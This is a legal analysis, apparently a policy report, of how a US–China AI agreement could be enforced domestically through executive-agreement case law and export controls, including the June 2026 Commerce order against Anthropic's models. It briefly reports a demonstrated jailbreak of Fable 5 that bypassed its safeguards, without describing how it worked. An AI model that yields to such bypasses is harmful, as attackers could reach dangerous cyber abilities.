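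*United States v. Belmont* (1937) concerned money that a Russian metal company had deposited with August Belmont, a private banker in New York, before the Soviet government nationalized the company. Belmont's executors resisted paying it to the United States, and the lower courts agreed that enforcing a foreign confiscation would violate New York's public policy. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the president could recognize a government and settle claims with it in one arrangement, and that a state's policy could not block that arrangement. The Congressional Research Service quotes the opinion's statement that an international compact "is not always a treaty which requires the participation of the Senate."

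*United States v. Pink* (1942) extended the rule to the assets of a Russian insurer's New York branch, which a state official held. The Court described the power to settle claims as a modest one implied by the power to recognize governments. In both cases, the agreement determined who could collect money that already existed. Belmont's executors had to pay the deposit to a different creditor but did not have to change how they ran a business.

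The US Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is more helpful to a president, because an American company lost something it valued. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, said that Iran's atomic energy agency owed it about $3.4 million for site studies for a nuclear power plant. It sued in December 1979, a month after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran. A federal court granted attachments, orders that hold a defendant's property to pay any judgment. The property belonged to Iranian banks, and President Jimmy Carter had already frozen it.

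Under the Algiers Accords of January 19, 1981, Iran released the hostages, and the United States agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in U.S. courts. A new international tribunal would hear the claims instead. Carter canceled the attachments and ordered the banks to transfer the frozen assets. Ronald Reagan confirmed those orders in February and suspended the lawsuits that could go to the tribunal. Dames & Moore challenged both presidents' orders.

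The justices upheld different parts of Carter's orders on different grounds. Justice William Rehnquist relied on IEEPA to uphold the orders on attachments and the transfer of assets, because the statute let the president "nullify" and "compel" transactions in foreign property. That put these orders in Jackson's first category. The company's attachments had been insecure from the start, because they depended on a Treasury license that the government could revoke at any time. The Court reasoned that frozen assets serve as a bargaining chip in negotiations with a hostile country, and that private creditors could deprive the president of it if their attachments survived.

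IEEPA did not cover the suspension of lawsuits, because a suit to establish that Iran owes money is not itself a transaction in Iranian property, even if the winner later collects from that property (edited opinion in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*, 2013). The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, but Rehnquist doubted that it applied, since Congress had passed it to deal with countries that refused to recognize the citizenship of naturalized Americans.

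He upheld the suspension anyway because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Presidents had settled Americans' claims by executive agreement since at least 1799, and one scholar counted at least eighty such agreements between 1817 and 1917. In 1949, Congress set up a commission to distribute money from a settlement with Yugoslavia and from future ones, and it amended that law repeatedly as new settlements came in. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress had objected to a 1973 agreement that would have settled more than $105 million in claims against Czechoslovakia for $20.5 million, and had passed a law requiring its renegotiation. Congress did not object to the Algiers Accords in this way.

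Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow. The Court upheld the settlement because it was necessary to resolve a major dispute with another country and Congress had acquiesced in it. The Court did not hold that the president has a general power to settle claims. The claimants could still take their cases to the tribunal, and the Court left open whether the government owed Dames & Moore compensation for suspending its suit.

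In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), an executive agreement displaced a state law. California required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could find unpaid claims. Insurers that refused could lose their licenses. Meanwhile, President Bill Clinton had made an agreement with Germany, which set up a 10-billion-mark foundation with German companies to pay victims of the Nazi era, while an international commission would handle insurance claims. The Court set California's law aside by 5 votes to 4 because it interfered with the president's policy of settling these claims through negotiation and voluntary cooperation.

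In *Medellín*, the Bush administration cited all four decisions. Roberts replied that they concerned a narrow subject, the settlement of civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals. The president's power there rested on a long practice that Congress knew about and had not questioned, but the administration's lawyers did not identify any earlier case in which a president had ordered state courts to reopen final criminal judgments. A president enforcing the ceiling clause would face a similar difficulty, because he could not point to a long practice of capping private research through executive agreements.

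### Could an executive agreement alone bind a developer?

A president's lawyers could still make a serious argument that the agreement needs no separate statute to carry it out. They would begin with the wording of the ceiling clause, which tells courts to apply the agreement directly. They could then cite *Pink*, in which the Court gave the agreement with the Soviet Union a status similar to that of a treaty under the Supremacy Clause. If an executive agreement can be supreme law, courts could arguably follow the clause without a statute.

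The president's lawyers would then distinguish *Medellín* on its facts. Bush tried to make state courts reopen criminal convictions, a subject that the Constitution leaves mostly to the states. A limit on training would apply to a few companies in an interstate and international business, so it would not intrude on state courts. *Dames & Moore* also supports the view that congressional silence does not mean disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security. If the president could end a company's lawsuit to resolve a crisis with Iran, he could arguably delay a training run to reduce a danger that the United States and China both recognized. They might also cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Court attributed broad inherent powers over foreign affairs to the president.

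The developer has the better answers. Negotiators can word a clause to show that they want it to operate as domestic law, but the wording cannot give them lawmaking power they lack. Senate consent is part of what makes a self-executing treaty domestic law. If wording were enough, a president could give his own agreement more domestic force than many treaties that two-thirds of the Senate had approved.

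Distinguishing *Medellín* as a case about state courts does not help much either, because *Youngstown* involved a federal order to private companies in a national industry, and the president lost. Truman wanted the mills to keep producing, while the ceiling clause would make a developer stop, but in both cases the president would decide how a private owner may use its plant. *Dames & Moore* does not supply the missing authority, because Rehnquist relied on closely related statutes and long practice as well as on Congress's silence.

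*Curtiss-Wright* is also weaker support than its language suggests. A company was accused of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia during its war with Paraguay. Congress had passed a resolution that let the president ban such sales and set criminal penalties for violations. The Court therefore upheld a delegated power, and its broader remarks about inherent power were not necessary to the result. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court cast doubt on some of those remarks in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). The Court said there that Congress makes the law in foreign as well as domestic matters, and that the president remains subject to its ordinary checks.

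Even if a judge accepted that the ceiling clause was law, prosecutors would have no offense to charge. Since 1812, the Supreme Court has held that federal courts cannot punish an act as a crime unless Congress has made it one. In *Belmont* and *Pink*, the government sued for money, and in *Dames & Moore*, it stopped a company from pursuing a claim. None of these cases involved punishing a company for breaking a new rule of conduct. The government could ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the run, and seek penalties if the developer disobeyed it, but it would first have to persuade the judge that the president could make the rule.

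No court has ruled on an agreement like this one, but under current case law a developer would very probably win a challenge to a ceiling that rests on the agreement alone.

### Displacing a state law without creating a federal duty

A president has a better chance of using an agreement to remove a company's duty under state law. Suppose the release clause required both governments to keep the results of tests for dangerous abilities confidential, but a state required developers to publish them. A developer facing a state fine could cite the agreement in its defense. Under *Garamendi*, a court might set aside the publication requirement because it would disrupt a policy the president had agreed on with China.

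The defense might fail. After *Medellín*, the state could argue that *Garamendi* applies only to the settlement of claims, and that AI companies are asking for something different. It could also point out that four justices dissented in *Garamendi* because the agreements did not mention state disclosure laws. Negotiators could reduce that problem by naming the kinds of state law they meant to displace. A political commitment would be a weaker basis for the defense, because the majority in *Garamendi* relied on executive agreements that bound the United States.

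Winning such a case would not help the government enforce the example agreement. The decision in *Garamendi* freed insurers from California's disclosure rule, but it did not turn Clinton's agreement into federal rules that they had to follow. If a court set aside a state law that required testing before release, and federal testing remained voluntary, developers would have fewer legal duties. If a state law happened to match one of the agreement's limits, the president would benefit more from leaving it in place, though he could not order the state to keep it.

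### The powers that *Medellín* leaves in place

The *Medellín* majority left the president room to act on a non-self-executing obligation without waiting for Congress. Roberts wrote that the president may comply by other means, as long as they are consistent with the Constitution. These include using a power that Congress has already granted.

If BIS required a license to send model weights abroad, for example, a developer's duty would come from export control law and the rules made under it. In court, the developer and the government would argue about what Congress had allowed BIS to control. The judge would not have to decide whether the agreement with China was self-executing or even binding.

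The government can win that argument for one part of an order and lose it for another. IEEPA let Carter cancel attachments on Iranian property, but its text did not cover the lawsuits, and the Supreme Court upheld Reagan's order suspending them only because of the history of claims settlements. The example agreement has no such history to fill a gap in a statute. For the ceiling clause, the government would therefore need a statute whose text covers a company training its own model, on chips in the United States, before it sends anything abroad.

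## Using export control rules

Export control law is a natural place to look for such a statute because BIS already uses it to give orders to chip and AI companies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) requires the president to control exports, mainly of items with both civilian and military uses. BIS does most of this work through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it can amend without a vote in Congress.

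ECRA also gives officials a reason to act on a promise to another government. Its list of purposes, printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), includes carrying out "obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements". The statute lists multilateral export control regimes among these, and the non-binding Wassenaar Arrangement is one such regime. BIS could therefore cite the example agreement even if it were only a political commitment.

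A developer could cite other parts of the same list against the control. Under ECRA, national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology, and officials may use their powers only to further all the listed objectives. The developer might argue that a limit agreed with China would sacrifice that lead.

### Items, users and activities

ECRA covers goods, software and technology ("items") when they leave the United States, move between foreign countries, or pass to a new user or use within a foreign country. It also covers certain activities of "US persons", who include American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States.

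BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of more than 3,000 items, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo on how far current statutes could support AI regulation. Each entry has a classification number. In 4E091, the number for certain AI model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An exporter uses the number and the destination to find out whether it needs a license.

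An unlisted item may still need a license because of who will receive it or how they will use it. BIS requires licenses for shipments to the foreign companies and organizations on its Entity List. Its "catch-all" controls also cover exports of any item that the exporter knows will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

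Section 744.6 of the EAR forbids US persons to "support" certain weapons programs and military intelligence services without a license, even when they supply nothing on the control list. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (August 2026 text) defines support to include any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist one of the listed programs. In October 2022, BIS used the same rule to stop US persons from helping to make advanced chips in China, reasoning that such work could involve support for weapons.

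Congress has since given BIS more power over activities than the agency uses. In December 2022, Congress extended ECRA to activities relating to any foreign "military, security, or intelligence services" (current U.S. Code). BIS proposed wider controls of this kind in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024). Two years later, section 744.6 still covered only military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

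Several ordinary words have special meanings in these rules. The table paraphrases the EAR sections *Export* and *Release* (from BIS) and *Published* (from the eCFR), ECRA's definition of technology, and the usual meaning of source code.

| Term | Meaning | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it | Copying model weights to a server in Ireland |
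| Release | Letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging either with them in speech or writing | Showing training code to an engineer on a work visa |
| Technology | Information necessary to develop, produce or use an item | Unpublished instructions for making an advanced chip |
| Source code | A program in the form that programmers write, before software converts it into the object code that a machine runs | The program that manages a training run |
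| Published | Available to the public without restrictions on passing it on | A model that anyone may download and share |

An export in this sense needs a license only if BIS controls it. Publishing an unclassified item usually removes it from the EAR altogether.

Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export. BIS treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawful permanent residents of the United States and some refugees do not count as foreign persons. A developer might therefore need a license to share controlled technology with one of its engineers but not with a colleague of the same nationality who holds a green card.

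### From a letter to a published rule

BIS can impose a control on one company before it writes a general rule. Under ECRA, it can notify the company that a specific export requires a license. This notice, known as an is-informed letter, takes effect at once and needs no public comment. Under section 744.6, an official can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days.

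On August 26, 2022, BIS sent such a letter to Nvidia, requiring licenses for exports of certain AI chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later, it issued a general rule on exports of advanced chips to China. BIS could carry out the transfer clause in the same order, first sending letters to the few developers whose models the two governments had listed, then adding those models' weights to the control list so that the duty applied to everyone.

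Before amending the EAR, officials must notify one committee in each chamber of Congress and explain the change, but they do not have to wait for either committee's approval. BIS can publish an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. ECRA has a separate procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies", which requires a comment period but lets BIS impose interim controls by letter. Once a control exists, the statute sets a goal of deciding license applications within about 30 days.

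These steps can take weeks when an administration wants a control badly, but they can also stall for years, as they did with the intrusion software controls. If China expected prompt action under the example agreement, American negotiators could promise letters within days and a published rule by a fixed date.

### Penalties and court review

A person who willfully violates the EAR can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose a civil fine. In January 2025, the maximum was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. For a developer that sold foreign access worth $500 million without a required license, the maximum civil fine could reach $1 billion. A developer that posted weights online for free might face a maximum of only $374,474 per violation, because the transaction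 would have no obvious price.

A large developer would probably worry more about losing its export privileges. A denial order bars a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR and bars other businesses from joining it in an export transaction. For example, the developer could no longer ship controlled chips to its own data centers abroad. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without hearing from the company first, and can then renew it.

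ECRA also makes these decisions unusually hard to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) generally requires agencies to seek comments on new rules and lets companies sue over arbitrary decisions. ECRA's section on administrative procedure exempts most export control functions from these provisions. The main exception is civil penalties. Under the *Penalties* section of the U.S. Code, BIS can impose them only after notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing.

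A developer could still go to court. In a 2010 case under an older export statute, a federal appeals court sent Micei International's challenge to Commerce Department sanctions to a district court. Judges would probably still consider a claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under ECRA. The APA exemption would therefore protect a hasty or poorly explained export control much better than it would protect an order about conduct that involves no export.

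### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS has written one general control on the weights of advanced AI models. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on January 15, 2025. The rule mainly governed chip exports, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes, the control applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

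Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security planned to publish a formal rescission and later a replacement.

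A year later, BIS had published neither. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind the rule, and that the rule was still legally in effect even though nobody was enforcing it. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

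A developer that exports covered weights without a license is relying on a press release saying the government would not enforce the license requirement. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a later administration could in theory pursue exports made during the period of non-enforcement. The developer would have a reasonable defense that it had relied on the press release, but that defense would be much weaker for exports made after BIS announced that enforcement would resume.

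BIS's later work on AI exports has concerned chips. In January 2026, it issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it easier to sell certain advanced chips to China. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on worldwide chip exports, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026), which drew on a Reuters story. The department announced no replacement. Neither action created a new control on model weights.

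Even if BIS enforced entry 4E091, the entry would not be enough to carry out the transfer clause. Its threshold is 100 times the example agreement's ceiling on training. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about a twentieth of the computing needed to reach that threshold, and the model would be exempt anyway because OpenAI published the weights. The entry is still a useful precedent for how BIS would describe weights as a controlled technology and set a technical threshold for them.

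The government abandoned the rule so quickly that a foreign partner would be concerned. Chip controls have changed just as quickly. According to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed the ban a few months later, and announced in December that it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200.

### Remote access and the bill to cover it

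Most people use advanced AI models through the developers' servers and never receive the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers who use American software this way. A control on weights would stop a developer from sending a copy to a customer in Singapore but would not clearly stop that customer from using the model remotely.

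The same gap affects chips. A Chinese company that cannot get a license to import an advanced chip may be able to rent computing time on one in another country. The chip does not move, so the rental does not fit the usual definition of an export.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to close this gap. The bill would extend export control jurisdiction to foreign persons' remote access to controlled American technology. It had not become law by June, when BIS ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models. That order revived the question of whether access already counts as an export.

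If Congress enacted the bill, BIS would have a much firmer basis for the part of the transfer clause that covers access to listed models. BIS could also require a license before a foreign company rented controlled American chips for a training run above the ceiling. The bill would not apply to an American company training its own model on chips in the United States, because no foreign person would be using remote access.

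### Applying the rules to transfer, release and reporting

The transfer clause would treat model weights much as the EAR already treat other controlled technology. BIS could add the weights of listed models to the control list and deny licenses for most recipients. Developers would then need a license to send copies to foreign partners, foreign data centers, and perhaps some of their own staff.

Open publication is harder to control. Under the present definition, weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download and share are no longer subject to the EAR, so BIS would have to amend the definition to cover listed models. It has already done this to keep control of some published encryption software and files that let a machine make a gun. The change would invite a free speech challenge. ECRA also bars controls on certain "informational materials" that Congress exempted from IEEPA,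 and it is not settled whether model weights qualify.

BIS could enforce part of the release clause by making government testing a condition of an export license. ECRA expressly allows conditions on licenses. A developer that wanted to send weights abroad would have to submit the model for testing, and BIS could refuse the license if the results were bad. For a model that foreign customers use only through the developer's servers, the testing requirement would work reliably only if the law treated that access as an export.

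A release limited to Americans would escape that condition. A developer might not want to limit its release this way, because it would have to check every user's nationality or residence status and give up its foreign revenue. BIS could thus delay many worldwide releases without a general power to approve AI products. But if a developer built a reliable system for excluding foreign persons, export law would give BIS no evident basis for keeping the model from American customers.

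For the reporting clause, BIS could use its power to require information necessary to carry out ECRA. It could ask the developer of a listed model where copies of the weights are and which foreign persons can access them. If a control applied above a certain amount of training compute, BIS could also argue that it needed to know which models had passed that amount. Ignoring an EAR reporting requirement is a violation that carries the same maximum penalties as an unlicensed export.

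That argument weakens at the low thresholds in the example agreement. A university that owns 20 H100s and trains small models for its own research may have no controlled export for BIS to monitor. A permanent register of every such cluster would look more like a survey of domestic industry, which the DPA suits better.

### Why the ceiling clause does not fit

According to CSET, export controls do not or could not cover activities that occur completely within the United States and involve no foreign persons. Suppose an American company trains a model above 10^24 FLOP in Texas, using only American staff, and keeps the weights on its own servers. Nothing leaves the country, and no foreign person receives technology or source code. ECRA's term "in-country transfer" does not apply either, because the statute defines it as a change of use or user within a foreign country.

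LawAI is somewhat more open to the idea. Its memo says that BIS could in theory use the EAR to license activities related to creating AI models, but that a comprehensive licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. The most plausible route would be the rule on support by US persons, because its ban on supporting chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, including inside the United States. BIS might announce that any training run above the ceiling could support such weapons and therefore needs a license.

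BIS would have some basis for this in ECRA, which allows controls on activities that "may support" the development of these weapons. It could also cite its October 2022 restrictions on work at Chinese chip factories, which likewise relied on a possible connection to weapons. But those restrictions applied to identified kinds of factories, whereas a training run for a general-purpose model serves no known weapons program, and ECRA authorizes controls on activities relating to "specific" weapons. If BIS could treat general computing as support because someone might later misuse the result, it could require licenses for a large part of American science on the same theory.

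The government might also argue that stopping a training run prevents a later export, since a foreign intelligence service could steal the finished weights. It could cite ECRA, which allows "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the statute. But BIS could address theft more directly by controlling transfers. A judge would also probably read the clause as covering only the enforcement of export controls, since a broader reading would give BIS power over anything worth stealing. A developer would very likely defeat a general ceiling that rested on either argument.

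#### Foreign staff

Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, which gives BIS some influence over training even when the computers are American. If BIS controlled the weights or the technology used to train a model, a developer would need licenses to share them with many of these researchers. BIS could then grant the licenses on the condition that the developer train nothing above the ceiling.

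The company could refuse the condition and move the affected employees to other work, though that could be expensive. Rozenshtein warns that restricting foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a model's safety problems and make it harder for American companies to hire. A developer with enough citizens and permanent residents on its staff could still complete the run lawfully. The ceiling would therefore depend on who worked at each company, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

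#### Foreign chip suppliers

American companies design most of the chips that developers use for training, but factories in Taiwan make many of them. BIS already applies the EAR to some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. However, a shipment from Taiwan to Texas is neither an export from the United States nor a reexport from one foreign country to another, so BIS could not simply require a license for it and deny the license to companies that exceed the ceiling.

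BIS could try to impose the limit earlier in the supply chain. An American chip designer has to send technical designs to the factory in Taiwan, and that is an export. BIS might require a license for it, on the condition that the designer not sell the finished chips to anyone who breaks the limit. The condition would be formally tied to an export, but its purpose would be to control what buyers do inside the United States. Congress also said that BIS need not require licenses for emerging technology that American companies share with foreign manufacturers only so that the manufacturers can supply the goods. This wording does not forbid such a license, but a chip designer could cite it to argue that Congress did not expect BIS to use ordinary outsourcing to regulate domestic customers.

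#### Overseas data centers

BIS is in a stronger position when an American developer trains abroad. The developer, or the company that runs the data center, may need a license to bring in advanced chips, and sending controlled weights or technology to the site is also an export. BIS could make the ceiling a condition of those licenses. It already uses chip licenses to influence conduct abroad. Khawam explains that under the January 2026 rule, exporters of certain chips to China must certify that their customers screen their own users, partly to keep the Chinese military from gaining access.

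Inspectors would still have to confirm that the operator obeyed the condition, and critics doubt that BIS can verify even the current certifications. The limit would also not cover sites that use chips outside American jurisdiction. A developer that wanted to exceed the limit could avoid the license condition by training in the United States, where BIS has the least power to stop it.

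## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic and the voluntary framework

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to restrict two of Anthropic's newest AI models. The letter formally barred only foreign persons from using them without a license, but in practice it took both models off the market worldwide for more than two weeks. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The administration acted on its own security concerns, not on a promise to another government, but it used the same power that a president would probably try first when enforcing the transfer and release clauses.

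During the same summer, officials also influenced OpenAI's releases without issuing any order. The table shows which steps legally bound a company.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signed an executive order on AI security | None for developers | Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary review |
| June 12 | Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
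| June 26 | Commerce exempted certain organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5 | Narrowed the June 12 letter | Some US organizations regained access |
| Late June | White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None | OpenAI released it only to a small group |
| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the license requirement | Ended the restriction | Both Anthropic models returned on July 1 |
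| Early July | Officials reportedly approved a wider release of GPT-5.6 | None, according to the White House | OpenAI launched it publicly on July 9 |
| Early August | The administration finished its review framework | None; companies choose whether to take part | OpenAI submitted its next major model, Astra |

### The executive order of June 2

The administration had first asked for cooperation. In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, and strictly limited its release. That warning sped up the administration's work on AI security, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory a testing program should be then delayed the executive order for weeks.

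*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final text published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then submit these models for the voluntary review of up to 30 days and work with officials to select the trusted partners that receive them next.

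Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a license requirement, which is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing that a White House official later described. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export control law ten days later without violating the order, although this was hard to reconcile with the policy Trump had just announced.

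### The shutdown and the withdrawal

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. He ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, which it offered to the general public. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

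The letter did not bar American users from using either model. But Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks later, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) quotes the exemption, which covers organizations that Lutnick identified in an annex. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not exempt Fable 5.

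The list made the restriction much easier to apply, because Anthropic could check an organization's name far more reliably than a user's nationality. It also gave Commerce a say in which American organizations could use an American product. Export control law does not normally cover domestic customers, but for those two weeks Anthropic could not practically serve them except through an arrangement that Commerce accepted.

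On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms, based on a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

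Those commitments went beyond the original order, which covered only two models. No statute penalizes a failure to cooperate on a protocol for a future model, but Commerce could enforce the commitments by imposing another license requirement.

### Both sides' accounts of the danger

The dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Someone had demonstrated one for Fable 5, and the government worried that attackers could use it to access the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this was.

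David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials the jailbreak. Rozenshtein writes that this partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the export controls as a last resort after the company refused. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's response had damaged the government's trust in the company (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

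Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and said that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

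In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

The public evidence does not settle which side was right about the jailbreak. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them. That fear does not explain why Commerce restricted only Anthropic, since Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic was also already fighting the Pentagon over being designated a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete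 Hegseth cited the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. With such a standard, Anthropic could have shown that it had fixed the problem, and other developers could have avoided the same restriction.

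### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which let lawyers examine the authority Lutnick had claimed. He cited section 744.22 of the EAR, under which BIS can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Both provisions concern exports and similar transfers, so the government still had to show that such a transfer occurs when a person types a question into a model on an American server and receives an answer.

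#### Weights and access

The case for controlling model weights is fairly strong. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", so giving a foreign person a copy would fit the usual meaning of a release. But a control limited to weights would have affected only some of Anthropic's foreign employees, because its customers never received the weights.

Lutnick instead required a license for the models themselves, including access through an API. Mayer Brown considers both steps new. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model as controlled technology separately from its weights or source code, and it had long held that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. BIS gave that advice in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

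The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds further support for Anthropic's side in a 2016 BIS rule. BIS explained then that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees an answer but not the model's weights, structure or source code. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

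Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was exempt as a published item. That argument looks weaker, because customers could share Fable's answers but not the model itself.

#### Distillation and the comparison with object code

The government's best answer is that access can transfer a model's abilities even when the weights stay in place. In distillation, a company asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models this way. Commerce could therefore argue that unlimited access gives a foreign competitor much of what it would gain from a copy of the weights.

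The Harvard Law Review's essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, though this is slow and difficult. Even so, the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not turn a chat with a model into a controlled release.

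This comparison works best for foreign users inside the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code to another country can still count as an export. For them, Anthropic's stronger argument would be that the model stayed on its servers and only the answers crossed the border.

Copying a model through distillation also requires far more queries than most users send. If distillation was the main concern, Commerce could have limited bulk use or required Anthropic to detect suspicious patterns. The ban on every foreign employee of every customer blocked much use that could not have copied the model.

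#### Outputs as technology

Rozenshtein raises a theory that avoids the dispute over access. The EAR control some software and equipment for cyberattacks. If a model's answer contained the information needed to build such a tool, the answer might be controlled technology. Sending it to a user abroad would then be an export, even though the model stayed where it was.

The theory could support a control on certain dangerous answers, but it does not fit the June letter well. Lutnick named two models, not a category of answers, and did not identify the controlled items the models' answers might help someone develop. Most of what Fable produced for its customers presumably had nothing to do with any controlled item. The Harvard Law Review's essay adds that future answers do not exist yet, so a ban on receiving them might again regulate only "potential access".

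Commerce could respond that it had to block everything because Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein sees this as the justification a total ban would need. The legal question would then depend largely on the disputed jailbreak, and on whether a narrow bypass shows that the filters as a whole had failed.

#### The worldwide scope

Even a broad definition of export would not explain why the letter applied to every country. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in a limited set of countries, yet the letter required a license even for a Canadian accountant. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often used is-informed letters for chip exports to China, usually to restrict dealings with specific parties, and calls the Anthropic letter's breadth unprecedented.

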